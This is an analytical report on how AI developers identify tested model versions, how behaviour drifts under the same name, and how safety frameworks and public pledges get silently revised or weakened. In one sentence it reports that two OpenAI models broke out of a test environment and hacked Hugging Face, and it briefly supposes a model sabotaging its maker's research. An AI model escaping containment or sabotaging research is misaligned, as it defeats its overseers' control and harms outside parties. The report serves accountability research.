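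The card gives scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, which are names of product variants, not fixed versions. If the hospital's programmers were careful, its software requests gpt-5-2025-08-07 from the API. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on that date, so the auditor could reasonably guess that this version is close to what OpenAI tested. But the card doesn't link the identifier to any of its results, so the auditor would also have to guess which variant's score to use before sending any requests to the model.

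Even if OpenAI supplied the missing identifier, the auditor would still need to know whether the hospital's requests reach that snapshot. Each API response includes a model name, but OpenAI fills in that field. Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind the name are the ones OpenAI tested.

OpenAI's Usage Policies apply to its whole service, not to a particular snapshot, so an auditor can't tell which revision applied to the model during testing or whether the same rules apply now. A reader who doesn't know what content was forbidden at the time can't fully interpret the safety scores. Rerunning the tests would avoid some of these problems, but OpenAI's terms restrict certain kinds of benchmarking.

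The first break would be the easiest to fix, since OpenAI could print the snapshot's identifier next to each score. Anthropic nearly does this. Its identifiers now refer to fixed snapshots, and it states in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released version. Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit because some results on dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but the result may not describe the model that Anthropic sells.

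The second break matters more to readers who trust the developer less. A business choosing a model will probably be satisfied if the model card and the API give the same snapshot name. A regulator investigating whether the developer has concealed a change needs evidence that is harder to fake than a name the developer enters itself.

### What a content hash can and cannot identify

A content hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each deployment by its hash and lets customers keep using old versions. An evaluator who writes down the hash can call the same version a year later and confirm that it is identical to the one tested. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other company in their sample.

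This is good evidence that fixed identification is feasible. Secrecy is not a strong objection, because a developer can publish a hash without revealing the weights. But a hash covers only the material used to compute it, so a company can change a system prompt or safety filter stored elsewhere without changing the hash. Identical files can also produce somewhat different answers on different chips or with different versions of the supporting software.

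The evaluator also has to trust that the host is running the files it claims to run. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that signs each answer along with a record of the software and settings it has loaded. Customers could check the signature without seeing the weights. AI companies would need new hardware and a way to manage the signing keys, which would be expensive at commercial scale. Even then, this wouldn't stop a company that controlled the entire signing system.

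Making the identifier cover everything also creates a difficulty, because some part of the system is nearly always changing. OpenAI has offered a broad identifier called system_fingerprint, a code it returns with an API response to identify the server configuration that produced the response. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026 by sending the same prompt with the same settings from one account to six model names, four of which were dated snapshots. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes. No code accounted for more than 18.8 percent of the responses for any name, so a system card that applied to only one code would have covered less than a fifth of the requests to that name.

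OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer API. Any replacement would need a rule for which changes matter enough to report, and Abraham and Bucknall propose some thresholds.

### Evidence that behaviour changed

The missing links don't show that companies skipped their safety tests. Seven of the nine developers publish numerical results, and six compare new versions with older ones. Abraham and Bucknall write that a low score reflects a lack of public evidence and is not evidence of misconduct or an intent to deceive.

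Missing links also do not show that a model's behaviour changed. The study's section on behavioural drift relies on what companies publish about aliases, precision and hashes, and includes no before-and-after tests of a model.

The many system_fingerprint codes are weak evidence too, because OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what the code covers, and two servers with different codes might give the same answers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored the outputs of 189 endpoints, each of them one model at one provider, for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the prompt "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the possible first words of its answer. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

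That study was done in 2025, before Ristea and Mavroudis collected their codes, so the two results are not directly comparable. Together they suggest that a company can vary its servers constantly with little visible effect on the model. But the letter "x" is a poor test of a safety filter, and it probably would not have revealed a loosened chemistry filter like Calder's. The method also can't distinguish a new model from a change to the servers. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

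The clearest evidence of a measured change comes from developers. OpenAI's GPT-5 addendum of October 2025 recorded a large one after OpenAI changed the model itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a smaller one that came from the system prompt alone.

On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its tool for programmers, limiting the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. While investigating complaints from users, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. On one test, the new instruction had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3 percent, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

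Two other changes that spring had added to the complaints. In March, Anthropic reduced how long the models reasoned by default and explained the change to users in the product at the time. Later that month it introduced a bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning in some sessions. The three problems affected different users at different times, so at first Anthropic had trouble telling them apart from the usual variation in feedback.

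The company reports the 3 percent figure without a margin of error, and the figure measures coding quality, not safety. It is still direct evidence that a short instruction can change a model's performance while its name and weights stay the same, and that a developer's own tests can miss the effect. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, so an outside evaluator testing Opus 4.7 through the API that week would have found nothing wrong.

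## How safety frameworks are revised and what developers announce

Safety frameworks can run to dozens of pages, so most readers will rely on the developer's own account of what changed rather than compare the new version with a saved copy of the old one. Zhu measured how much those readers would miss.

### Four kinds of revision account

In July, Calder switched from running danger tests every three months to every six. A redline would show "three" crossed out and "six" next to it. An itemised changelog would list each change, and the entry for this one might be as clear as "tests every six months instead of three" or as vague as "revised the testing schedule". A narrative announcement, typically a blog post, would explain the thinking behind the new version and might not mention the schedule. Calder could also publish version 1.3 with no account of the changes.

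Real developers have made very similar changes. When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024, it announced the change on its policy page and explained that its latest tests had finished three days late and that it wanted to avoid rushed testing. In February 2026, Microsoft changed how often it formally discusses improving its framework, from every six months to at least every twelve months. Its changelog, as Zhu quotes it, described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader would learn that the schedule had changed, but not that the discussions could now be half as frequent.

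A developer may describe one change specifically and another vaguely in the same changelog entry. In its July 2026 entry for version 3.4, Anthropic explained that it no longer has to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance, only with at least 200 employees. It also said it had revised its threshold for automated research "to better track the threat model of concern", so readers had to open the policy to find out whether the threshold had gone up or down.

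Zhu found 19 revisions in which a developer gave the new version its own label.

| Form of account | Revisions | Developers | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redline | 5 | Anthropic | Every changed word, but not which changes matter |
| Itemised changelog | 6 | Anthropic (2), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft | The changes the developer chose to list |
| Narrative announcement | 4 | Google DeepMind (2), Anthropic, Naver | The main themes and the reasons for them |
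| None | 4 | xAI | Only that there is a new version |

xAI has never published an account of what changed in a revision of its safety framework, so readers have to find the changes themselves. In December 2025 the framework still required a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1, at 49 percent, would have narrowly passed. In June 2026 xAI replaced that limit with general criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. This was one of 44 material changes that Zhu found in the revision.

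A redline can reveal changes that a developer leaves out of its prose summary. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026, it described the changes as two minor updates that did not significantly alter the policy's substance, plus some smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu traced 61 commitments through this revision and found five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. All five were visible in the redline, but in its summary Anthropic did not mention a change to the rule for deciding when a Risk Report must cover an internal model. It said that it had changed how it uses staff feedback on the reports, but not whether the change strengthened or weakened the commitment.

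Anthropic's description may have been accurate, since Zhu's definition of a material change is broad enough to include small ones. Readers could judge this for themselves only because Anthropic had published the redline. It did not publish one for version 3.0, by far its largest recent revision. That version was a complete rewrite, so a redline would have been mostly crossed-out text, and a full list of the changes would have been more useful.

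### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu collected the frameworks of twelve developers, a total of 43 framework files, along with nine related documents. Some of the 43 are files that a developer had replaced without changing the version label. Five of the developers (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) had never published a second labelled version, though METR had found that all twelve policies it reviewed provided in some way for updates.

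For the other seven developers, Zhu tracked individual commitments through twelve revisions. A commitment is a statement that the company does or will do something, at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu looked for each old commitment in the new version and recorded whether the developer had retained, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or relocated it to another document or a non-binding section. A commitment that appeared only in the new version counted as added. This produced 710 entries, each with one of these six outcomes.

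Some of Zhu's rules for judging changes affect the results. Zhu counted a change that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another as a weakening. Zhu also treated removing an item from a list that begins with "including" as a material change, because such a list defines what the commitment covers, but did not apply this rule to lists that begin with "for example".

Zhu then classed each material change as announced if someone who had read only the developer's account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was classed as partly announced if the account identified the commitment, or a specific group of commitments that included it, but didn't give the direction or substance of the change. It was classed as silent if the account didn't identify even the group, and a general phrase about refined processes didn't count as identifying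 one.

These categories give two versions of the silent revision rate:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework, from version 2.2 to 3.0, made 86 material changes. Zhu classed 28 as announced, 31 as partly announced and 27 as silent.

strict rate = (27 + 31) / 86 = 58 / 86 = 0.67

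lenient rate = 27 / 86 = 0.31

One of the announced changes was the removal of a promise to delete model weights in certain security situations. The passage Zhu cites from Anthropic's post doesn't mention deletion, but Zhu counted the change as announced because Anthropic explained in the post that it was loosening a whole group of commitments to act regardless of its competitors, including its pledge to pause.

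Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework required a full assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the computing power and efficiency behind a model, or after six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Version 3.0 replaced these triggers with Risk Reports every three to six months. Anthropic announced the new schedule but didn't mention that it had dropped the fourfold trigger.

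In one of its unannounced changes, Anthropic removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but were too poorly understood to have a firm threshold. Its post explaining the revision ran to more than 14,000 words but did not mention the list. Anthropic had accurately introduced the post as a discussion of "some of the thinking behind the changes".

### How much developers leave out

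Zhu could calculate rates for eight of the twelve revisions. The other four were xAI's, for which there was no account to assess.

| Revision | Form | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
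| OpenAI beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
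| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

On the strict reading, 252 of 392 material changes were silent. Developers did not mention 118 of these at all. For the other 134, a reader would know roughly where in the framework to look but would have to compare versions to find out what had changed.

Longer accounts did not reliably have lower strict rates. DeepMind had the lowest rate with an account of only 358 words, while Microsoft had the highest with 291. Developers who published itemised changelogs had a strict rate of 61 percent, slightly better than the 70 percent for those who wrote narratives, but the difference could easily be chance. Of the 56 ways to label three of the eight revisions as narratives, about 13 percent produce a gap at least as large.

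Zhu also found that developers who listed more items tended to have lower strict rates, with a rank correlation of −0.58 across the eight revisions. But the correlation fell to −0.13 when Zhu divided the number of items by the number of material changes, so the data don't show that listing a larger share of the changes lowers the rate. Microsoft listed proportionally more items (six for 21 changes) than Anthropic (eleven for 79), yet Microsoft's strict rate was much higher. The content of the items probably matters more than their number.

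Developers also left changes unannounced no less often after 1 January 2026, when California began requiring large developers to justify material changes. The strict rate was 60 percent in the three revisions before that date and 67 percent in the five after it, but these are too few revisions to show much about the law's effect.

### Whether the changes weaken commitments

Across all twelve revisions, including xAI's, Zhu found that 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated those commitments. Weakening changes were the majority in nine of the revisions.

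The 75 percent figure excludes 173 commitments that developers added. Counting each as a strengthening would lower the share of weakening changes to about 48 percent. Meta alone added 57 commitments in 2026, when it also made loss of control over an AI model one of the risks its framework covers. The rule for changes that strengthen a commitment in some ways and weaken it in others also raises the figure, which is 70 percent without those changes. Zhu's method also doesn't weigh a major new commitment against a minor deletion. It is therefore fair to conclude that developers usually loosened the commitments they changed, but not that their frameworks became weaker overall.

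Where developers published an account, 130 of 187 weakenings (70 percent) were silent on the strict reading, compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52 percent). On the lenient reading, the rates were nearly the same, at 61 of 187 weakenings (33 percent) and 16 of 54 strengthenings (30 percent), and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.74).

Developers were therefore about as likely to leave out a strengthening entirely as they were a weakening. The gap on the strict reading comes from partial announcements, which mention the subject of a change without making clear how the commitment changed. These account for 37 percent of weakenings and 22 percent of strengthenings. People who write changelogs may simply be keener to describe new measures.

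The p-value for the strict comparison is 0.022, which probably overstates the evidence. The test treats every change as independent, but changes in the same revision share a changelog and probably its writers. Zhu makes this objection to the same test when comparing forms of account. The pattern holds within seven of the eight revisions, but some of those had very few strengthenings. OpenAI's revision had two. Anthropic's version 3.0 had four, and its rates were almost the same, at 77 percent for weakenings and 75 percent for strengthenings.

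### How reliable the figures are

Zhu wrote the rules, held the hypothesis and made the final decision on disputed entries. No other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding, repeated it three times and did the later checks. Anthropic's own revisions account for 165 of the 392 material changes used for the main result.

The models might have coded Anthropic, their maker, leniently. The lenient rate for Anthropic's two revisions in the table is 24 percent combined, compared with 35 percent for the other companies. The gap could come from bias or from Anthropic's accounts being much longer. The coding wasn't flattering to Anthropic in other respects, since leaving out its revisions lowers the share of weakening changes across all companies from 75 to 67 percent. Independent human coders could settle the question, and Zhu has published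 the material they would need.

The hardest judgement was whether a developer had announced a change. Zhu measured agreement between coders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty entries. Their agreement with Zhu was 0.94 and 1.00 on which changes were material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. The lower two scores are below 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions.

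Almost all of this disagreement was about whether changes were announced or only partly announced, the distinction on which the strict rate depends. Even so, the strict rate differed little between coders. On the same sample, it was 52 and 55 percent using the two models' codes and 58 percent using Zhu's.

The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, mainly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that readers can't fully identify most changes from the developer's account than for any precise figure on how many changes developers leave out altogether.

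Both rates also depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. If a developer loosens three related commitments in a section and mentions only one, Zhu counts two silent changes, but someone counting by section might count none. When Zhu grouped the changes into 170 sections and counted a section as announced if any change in it was, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. The higher rates for individual changes are more relevant to a reader who depends on one particular commitment, such as an auditor checking how often a company tests its models.

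Nobody has made the same measurement for banks' risk policies or drug companies' safety procedures, so it's impossible to tell whether 64 percent is unusually high. Zhu acknowledges that the study has no comparison group.

### What OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta changed

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta, in December 2023. According to Zhu, OpenAI promised in it to keep enabling "external research and government access" so that others could test its models in more depth. In version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI makes a weaker commitment that doesn't mention governments. It agrees to work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

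The twelve-item change log that OpenAI appended to version 2 omits this change. OpenAI introduced the list with "Key changes include", so it did not claim that the list was complete. But letting outsiders test a model is surely a key part of a safety framework, and the list does include OpenAI's decision to give safety drills lower priority.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further, often for a particular purpose). "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. He seems to have been referring to a footnote that Zhu also found missing from the change log. Under that footnote, if a model is below OpenAI's "High" danger threshold,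 versions of it that OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

This exemption makes some sense, because a slightly modified version of a safe model will often be safe too. But fine-tuning can give a model new abilities, so the exemption is important enough to list in the change log. OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered Adler directly. After the release of GPT-4.1, CyberScoop asked OpenAI to clarify its policies, and a spokesperson pointed to passages in the new framework.

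The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on the change log because it was incomplete. He noticed, for example, that OpenAI had removed its explicit references to "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody has yet identified, and this change is not among the log's twelve items. He also objected that OpenAI had downgraded the risk of models acting autonomously over long periods from one it tracks to one it only researches. In the change log, OpenAI listed this risk among its new "Research Categories" without explaining that the old framework had set danger thresholds for autonomy. By contrast, it said directly that it was moving nuclear and radiological risks to the new category.

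OpenAI did list two other controversial changes. It stopped treating persuasion as a risk under the framework, and it allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The next day, Goldman and Kahn published objections to both changes, along with one researcher's argument that the company's terms of service were a reasonable place to deal with persuasion. Such debate is much easier when a company lists its changes openly. The opening of the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), instead emphasized "a sharper focus" and "stronger requirements".

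DeepMind's best-known wording change concerns models that speed up AI research. Under version 2.0 of its framework, as Zhu quotes it, a model crossed the first threshold if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Under version 3.0, published in September 2025, the model must have "been used" this way, and progress is compared with "historical rates". DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions. Zhu counts the change as partly announced because readers knew that DeepMind had changed the definitions but not that this one had become less precise.

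Under Zhu's rules, deleting "2x" might not have been material by itself, since DeepMind had offered the number only as an example. Removing the years 2020 to 2024 matters more, because without a fixed baseline two people could look at the same rate of progress and disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. Removing "can" may matter most, because the new wording, read literally, means that a model crosses the threshold only after somebody has used it to accelerate AI research, however capable it was beforehand.

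Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, uses the phrase "historical rates" and suggests a test for it in a footnote. The test looks at how quickly models reach the top scores on new benchmarks. Progress would count as substantially faster if this took six months or less for at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields. An outsider could check whether progress had met these thresholds, even if the thresholds themselves are open to dispute.

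In the same revision, Meta openly weakened a commitment. In its change log, Meta quotes both the old measure for models with a "high" level of risk, "Do not release", and the new one, "Deploy with mitigations". It also reports changing the measure for "critical" risk from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Zhu counts the change for high-risk models as announced.

The practical difference may be smaller than these labels suggest. The old framework already required Meta to reduce a high-risk model's danger to a moderate level, and the new one allows the company to deploy such a model only after showing that its safeguards have done so. The new framework is stricter in other respects. A model can now count as high-risk if it would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, whereas the main test used to be whether it would "uniquely enable" one.

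Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the new framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous". Readers could check that claim against the framework's last page, which shows the change from "Do not release".

### Files replaced under the same version label

A developer can also change a framework without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced while keeping the same version label. Most of the differences were trivial. OpenAI corrected punctuation, DeepMind fixed the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft fixed words that hadn't displayed properly. xAI removed "AISI" from a list of organisations that had helped choose topics for its biological weapons filter. Zhu didn't count this as a material change, because the sentence described something xAI had already done.

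Meta's replacement was more serious. Zhu writes that two of the nine replacements were material, but both material differences in the detailed list are in a single Meta file. Version 1.1 of Meta's framework, dated 3 February 2025, originally covered models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", according to an archived copy. Meta had deleted "match or" in a copy that Zhu dates to 28 March, which has the same version number, so the framework no longer covered a new Meta model that only equalled the best existing one. Meta also changed the test for withholding a model from whether it would help bring about "a catastrophic outcome" to whether it would help bring about "a threat scenario".

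In the change log to its 2026 framework, Meta quotes the old definition as covering models "that exceed" the most advanced ones. This is the edited wording, but the log has no entry for the edit, so someone relying on it would conclude that the framework had always been that narrow. The silent revision rate doesn't capture such changes because Zhu calculates it only between labelled versions.

### Anthropic's withdrawn compliance texts

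Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose promise to explain updates closely follows the wording of California's law. Its changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. When Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had removed all but the latest version from the site that hosts them, perhaps just by replacing each file with the next.

The changelog is hard to use without the old texts. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic revised its risk levels in all four categories of severe risk "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". A reader can't tell whether the levels became stricter or looser, and can't look up the earlier levels to compare.

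Some of Anthropic's older commitments have also moved to this document. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy contained detailed plans for security audits, including independent checks of its risk assessments and testing by renowned outside experts. Version 3.0 no longer includes these plans. Zhu found their nearest equivalent in the compliance framework, where Anthropic says more briefly that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Anthropic didn't mention the move in its account of version 3.0.

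Zhu had to use the July 2026 text for this comparison because the versions from around February were gone. Readers who didn't save an earlier copy can't check what Anthropic's compliance framework said about audits when the company removed audits from its main policy.

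## What happens to public promises over time

Readers can compare a new version of a safety framework with the old one, but a public promise can fail without any change to its text, as Calder's did when the outside laboratory's report had not appeared by the end of June. A company may also keep its promise, weaken it openly, delete it without telling anyone, or leave the wording alone while critics accuse it of doing something else.

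| Outcome | Promise | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | OpenAI, July 2026: a technical report on its models' attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI published it on 26 August 2026 |
| Overdue | Companies at the Seoul summit, May 2024: a safety framework by February 2025 | Mistral and Zhipu still had none in June 2026 |
| Removed without notice | Anthropic, July 2023: safety commitments to the White House | Anthropic deleted them from its website in early 2025 and listed them again by August |
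| Openly weakened | Anthropic, September 2023: a pause in training if its safeguards fell behind | Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 |
| Text unchanged, practice disputed | OpenAI, April 2025: extra safeguards for models rated "High" | OpenAI and its critics still disagree about what the text requires |

### Promises with a deadline

A promise to publish a single document is the easiest kind to check, because anyone can confirm whether the document exists. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson said that after a review the company would "publish a technical report of our learnings for everyone" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). OpenAI published the report a month later, but it had set no date, so there was no deadline to judge it against.

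Sixteen of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed in May 2024 to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next AI summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025. They could change their approach if they explained the change publicly, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

Four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed three days before the deadline (MLex, 2025). This brought the total to twenty signatories, although most accounts still refer to sixteen.

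The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies nine days after the deadline. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, and six of the sixteen got an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. The ten included Meta, which had published a framework a week before the deadline, because the Midas Project also judged the frameworks' contents. It found the danger thresholds vague at every company, including those that had published on time.

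METR checks only whether a company has published a framework. Its December 2025 list shows that ten of the original sixteen signatories had done so. Of the other six, IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing. Of the four companies that signed later, Magic and Nvidia had frameworks, while MiniMax and 01.AI did not. Nvidia kept its promise late, since an earlier METR list from 2025 includes it among the companies without a framework.

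At least two of the missing frameworks were still missing in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, reports that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) has published no framework. It also advises Mistral to publish a full one.

Mistral objected to the index as a whole, telling Axios that its models are open weight, so customers can download them and add whatever safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). This is a reasonable explanation for a missing filter but not for a missing framework, because Mistral was already releasing open-weight models when it signed in Seoul.

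Companies that published on time may not have promised much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review of twelve frameworks, concludes that many commitments are too vague for anyone to tell whether the company has kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median. For most signatories, outsiders can confirm that a framework exists but can learn little about whether the company follows it.

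### The White House commitments on Anthropic's website

In July 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and others made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration to test their systems before release, share information about managing risks, and do research on bias and discrimination. According to the September version of the text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended the commitments to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

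Around the end of February 2025, a month after a new president took office, Anthropic deleted these commitments from its transparency hub, the part of its website that describes its safety practices. The Midas Project spotted the deletion, and TechCrunch reported it. Anthropic appeared to have given no notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, which relayed the story. Anthropic left up a separate set of Biden-era commitments on sexual abuse imagery.

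People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported on 6 March that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had since said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments. His statement answered the most important question, whether the promise still stood, but didn't explain why the text had disappeared.

Anthropic later put the commitments back. The version of the page dated 28 August 2025 lists them fourth among eight sets of voluntary commitments. It's unclear when they returned. An archived copy from Anthropic marked "Last updated Nov 19, 2024" also includes them, but it describes the Anthropic Economic Index, which launched in February 2025, so someone must have edited the page without changing the date. That copy could be from before or after the deletion.

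Anthropic now links to an archived copy of the page for each half-year since January 2025. This is better than no history, but one copy every six months could easily miss a deletion that the company reverses within weeks.

Restoring a promise to a list also doesn't show how the company is keeping it. Most sections of Anthropic's page end by naming the commitments they relate to, such as the Seoul commitments or a G7 code of conduct, but no section in the August 2025 or July 2026 version names the general White House commitments of 2023. A reader who wants to know what Anthropic has done about bias research since 2023 has to work out which practices relate to that promise.

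### Anthropic's pledge to pause

When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it said the policy would require it to pause training temporarily if its models got ahead of its safety procedures. On 24 February 2026 it published version 3.0, which removed that requirement. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) reports that a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" replaced the mandatory pause and let the company decide whether to continue. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

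Nobody outside Anthropic could have enforced the old pledge when the company made it, although Tech Newsday calls it "binding". Anthropic also decided for itself whether its safeguards were good enough. Managers who wanted to continue under the old policy would have had to argue that the safeguards were adequate. The new policy lets them concede that the safeguards are inadequate and argue instead that competitors are too close.

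Anthropic left many smaller changes out of its account of version 3.0 but explained the change to the pause at length. Readers of its page on voluntary commitments could still miss that change. In both the August 2025 and July 2026 versions of the page, Anthropic promises that "when models reach certain capability thresholds, we will implement additional safeguards". In the later version, it added that it had updated the policy in February "to reflect our current understanding of AI", but did not mention the pause.

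Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer would accomplish little. If it stopped and its rivals didn't, the world would soon have equally dangerous models from companies that might be less careful, and Anthropic would have less influence over what happened next. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member defended the change as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow development alone without help from regulators.

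This argument works best for dangers that any leading developer could create. If three companies already sell a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon, keeping a fourth such model off the market does little to reduce the risk. The argument works less well for dangers that come from Anthropic's own systems, such as a model that sabotages the company's research, because Anthropic could avoid those by pausing, regardless of what its competitors did.

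The argument also doesn't explain why Anthropic made the promise in 2023, when it already had competitors and none of them had a similar policy. Perhaps it expected rivals or governments to follow and concluded by 2026 that they hadn't followed far enough. OpenAI had added its own clause about competitors ten months earlier, which was some evidence for that conclusion.

Critics objected that other people had relied on the promise, and Anthropic had given them reason to. On its August 2025 page, Anthropic called the policy "a model for industry-wide safety standards" and cited it as part of how it was meeting the Seoul commitments. An official deciding whether companies needed a law, or a researcher deciding where to work, could reasonably have taken the pledge into account. A pledge to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, which is usually when competitors are close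 behind. A pledge to pause only with a comfortable lead doesn't cover that situation.

Critics also worry that each company that loosens its commitments gives the others a reason to do the same. OpenAI's clause came first, then Anthropic's rewrite, then Meta's replacement of "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" in April 2026. This order fits the critics' worry but doesn't show that one company was responding to another.

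It is hard to establish how much anyone relied on the pledge. Anthropic had warned from the beginning that the policy would change, and the Seoul text allowed companies to make changes if they explained them. To show harm, a critic would need an example of a law that a government didn't write, or a safeguard that a rival adopted, because of Anthropic's promise. The loss of credibility is easier to see, because anyone reading Anthropic's next promise about what it will do under pressure knows that it withdrew an earlier one partly because of pressure from competitors.

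METR's *Published company policies* lists four more versions of the policy since the rewrite. In July, the Future of Life Institute was still urging the company to "reverse the RSP 3.0 walk-back on pause commitments".

### The July 2026 safety index

That recommendation comes from the institute's regular index of company safety practices, which covers nine developers. The institute's staff collected public documents, test results and survey answers, and organised them under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each domain, from A to F. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

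Five companies completed the survey, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Axios reports that Anthropic received an overall grade of C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. Some of them cited competitors as a reason. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and thought it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

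Readers can check the finding against the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In its summary, the institute recommends that DeepMind "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments" but doesn't quote the old and new wording, so the finding is harder to verify for that company.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further and wrote that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is too strong for Meta at least, whose new framework still bars it from deploying a high-risk model without effective safeguards.

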